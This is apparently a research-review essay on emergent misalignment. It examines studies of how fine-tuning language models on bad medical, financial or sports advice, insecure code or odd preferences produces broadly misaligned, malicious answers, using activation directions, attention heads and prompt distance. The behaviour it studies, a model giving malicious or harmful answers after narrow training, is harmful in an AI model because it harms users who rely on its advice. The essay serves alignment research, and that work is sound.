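The direction for general misalignment is good evidence of linear structure, and it probably helps explain how these models produce bad answers. But the narrow solution is linear too, so the hypothesis is equally compatible with both. To explain why the model learned one and not the other, we need to look at the loss, the data and the training method. As Soligo and colleagues note, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, even though the idea that concepts are directions was already popular.

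In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an easier way to get the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. Runs that fitted the training data better were generally more misaligned. On the largest sets of test questions, no run had both a lower training loss than another run and an alignment score more than about 4 points higher out of 100. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' claim that the general solution is hard to avoid, although changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention.

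### Shifts on training prompts and on other prompts

If training on one topic moves activations along a shared direction, the activation shift should look similar on prompts about other topics. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA, in three combinations of model, training data and test questions. They averaged the shifts on the training prompts and found the directions in which the shifts varied most around that average. They then tried to reconstruct the shift on each test prompt from the average and the top k directions.

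With 128 directions, the average cosine between the reconstructed and true shifts at the last token of the prompt was about 0.7 to 0.9. These layers have 5,120 dimensions, so 128 random directions would give a cosine of only about 0.16. This suggests that the fine-tuned models moved activations in similar ways on both kinds of prompt. But the cosine rose steadily as the number of directions increased from one to 128, so a single direction does not adequately describe the shift.

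They also tested whether the original model could be used to predict which test prompts would shift most like the training prompts. For each test prompt, they computed how much of its activation lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations. With 128 directions, a curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the shifts at layer 32, but only 26% at layer 64, the final layer. Overlap with random directions explained 3% and 4%. When they averaged over all the tokens in a prompt instead of using the last token, overlap with the training prompts' directions explained 25% at layer 32 and 18% at layer 64.

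This comes close to predicting activation shifts from the base model's geometry. But the overlap indicates only how similar two shifts will be. To predict their direction, Zhang and colleagues needed the shifts on the training prompts, which they could measure only after fine-tuning. The overlap is also computed from whole activations, as in the formula for one gradient step, rather than from the direction of any particular concept.

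### Shared attention heads

Models could converge on the same direction but compute it differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each for medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer.

For each model, they estimated a misalignment direction at layer 23 as the difference between the mean activations for bad and good answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activation towards that direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. Each model had 368 candidate heads, so if the rankings were unrelated, even one head appearing in all three top fives would be very unlikely.

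To test whether the heads mattered, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model and counted misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to the behaviour, and in a further test the three shared heads could partly replace each other across models. But this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the heads in the same way, because a head's output also changes when its input does. The test used only nine prompts and one training run per model. The three models also started from the same weights and had similar training data, and Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three directions from answers that the medical model had written.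 The shared heads may therefore reflect the starting model and the data as much as misalignment in general.

### How far the shared direction extends

The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, checked whether the misalignment direction would still be the same for data in a different format. They rewrote the medical questions as requests to complete a piece of code, with the same bad advice as the function's output. They also used insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The table shows the average cosine between the misalignment directions of models fine-tuned on different datasets:

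| Model | Datasets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions for bad medical advice and odd musical tastes nearly matched, although the two have little in common except a conversational format. Changing only the format lowered the cosine similarity considerably. Changing the format also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

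Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still steer a model towards the same behaviour, so Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers went up, whereas removing the model's own direction brought the rate down. If the insecure-code direction had just been a poor estimate of a shared one, removing it should have lowered the rate slightly or had little effect. The result is hard to reconcile with a single direction that explains emergent misalignment in general.

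"Misalignment" may also not be a single behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, although less than training on the most downvoted ones. A direction for bad advice doesn't obviously explain why upvoted answers would have this effect. Fine-tuning on a new kind of data may simply have weakened the model's earlier safety training.

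In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then tried to reverse the misalignment with further training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Sudden changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

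Li and colleagues propose that distance from the training data predicts malicious answers better than a shared direction does. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts, and measured the cosine distance of each of the 822 from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

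This probably overstates how well the answer to a single prompt can be predicted. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern held in many layers. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for a malicious answer. For insecure code, they found no strong relation of this kind.

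Even so, distance has a practical advantage, because researchers can compute it from the original model and the training prompts before fine-tuning. It doesn't require a concept to have a direction, and it gives different predictions for different datasets. But neither distance nor the shared misalignment direction could predict how paraphrasing a prompt or adding random tokens would change the answers. Li and colleagues could predict those changes only by fitting a separate direction for each dataset, using scores from models they had already fine-tuned.
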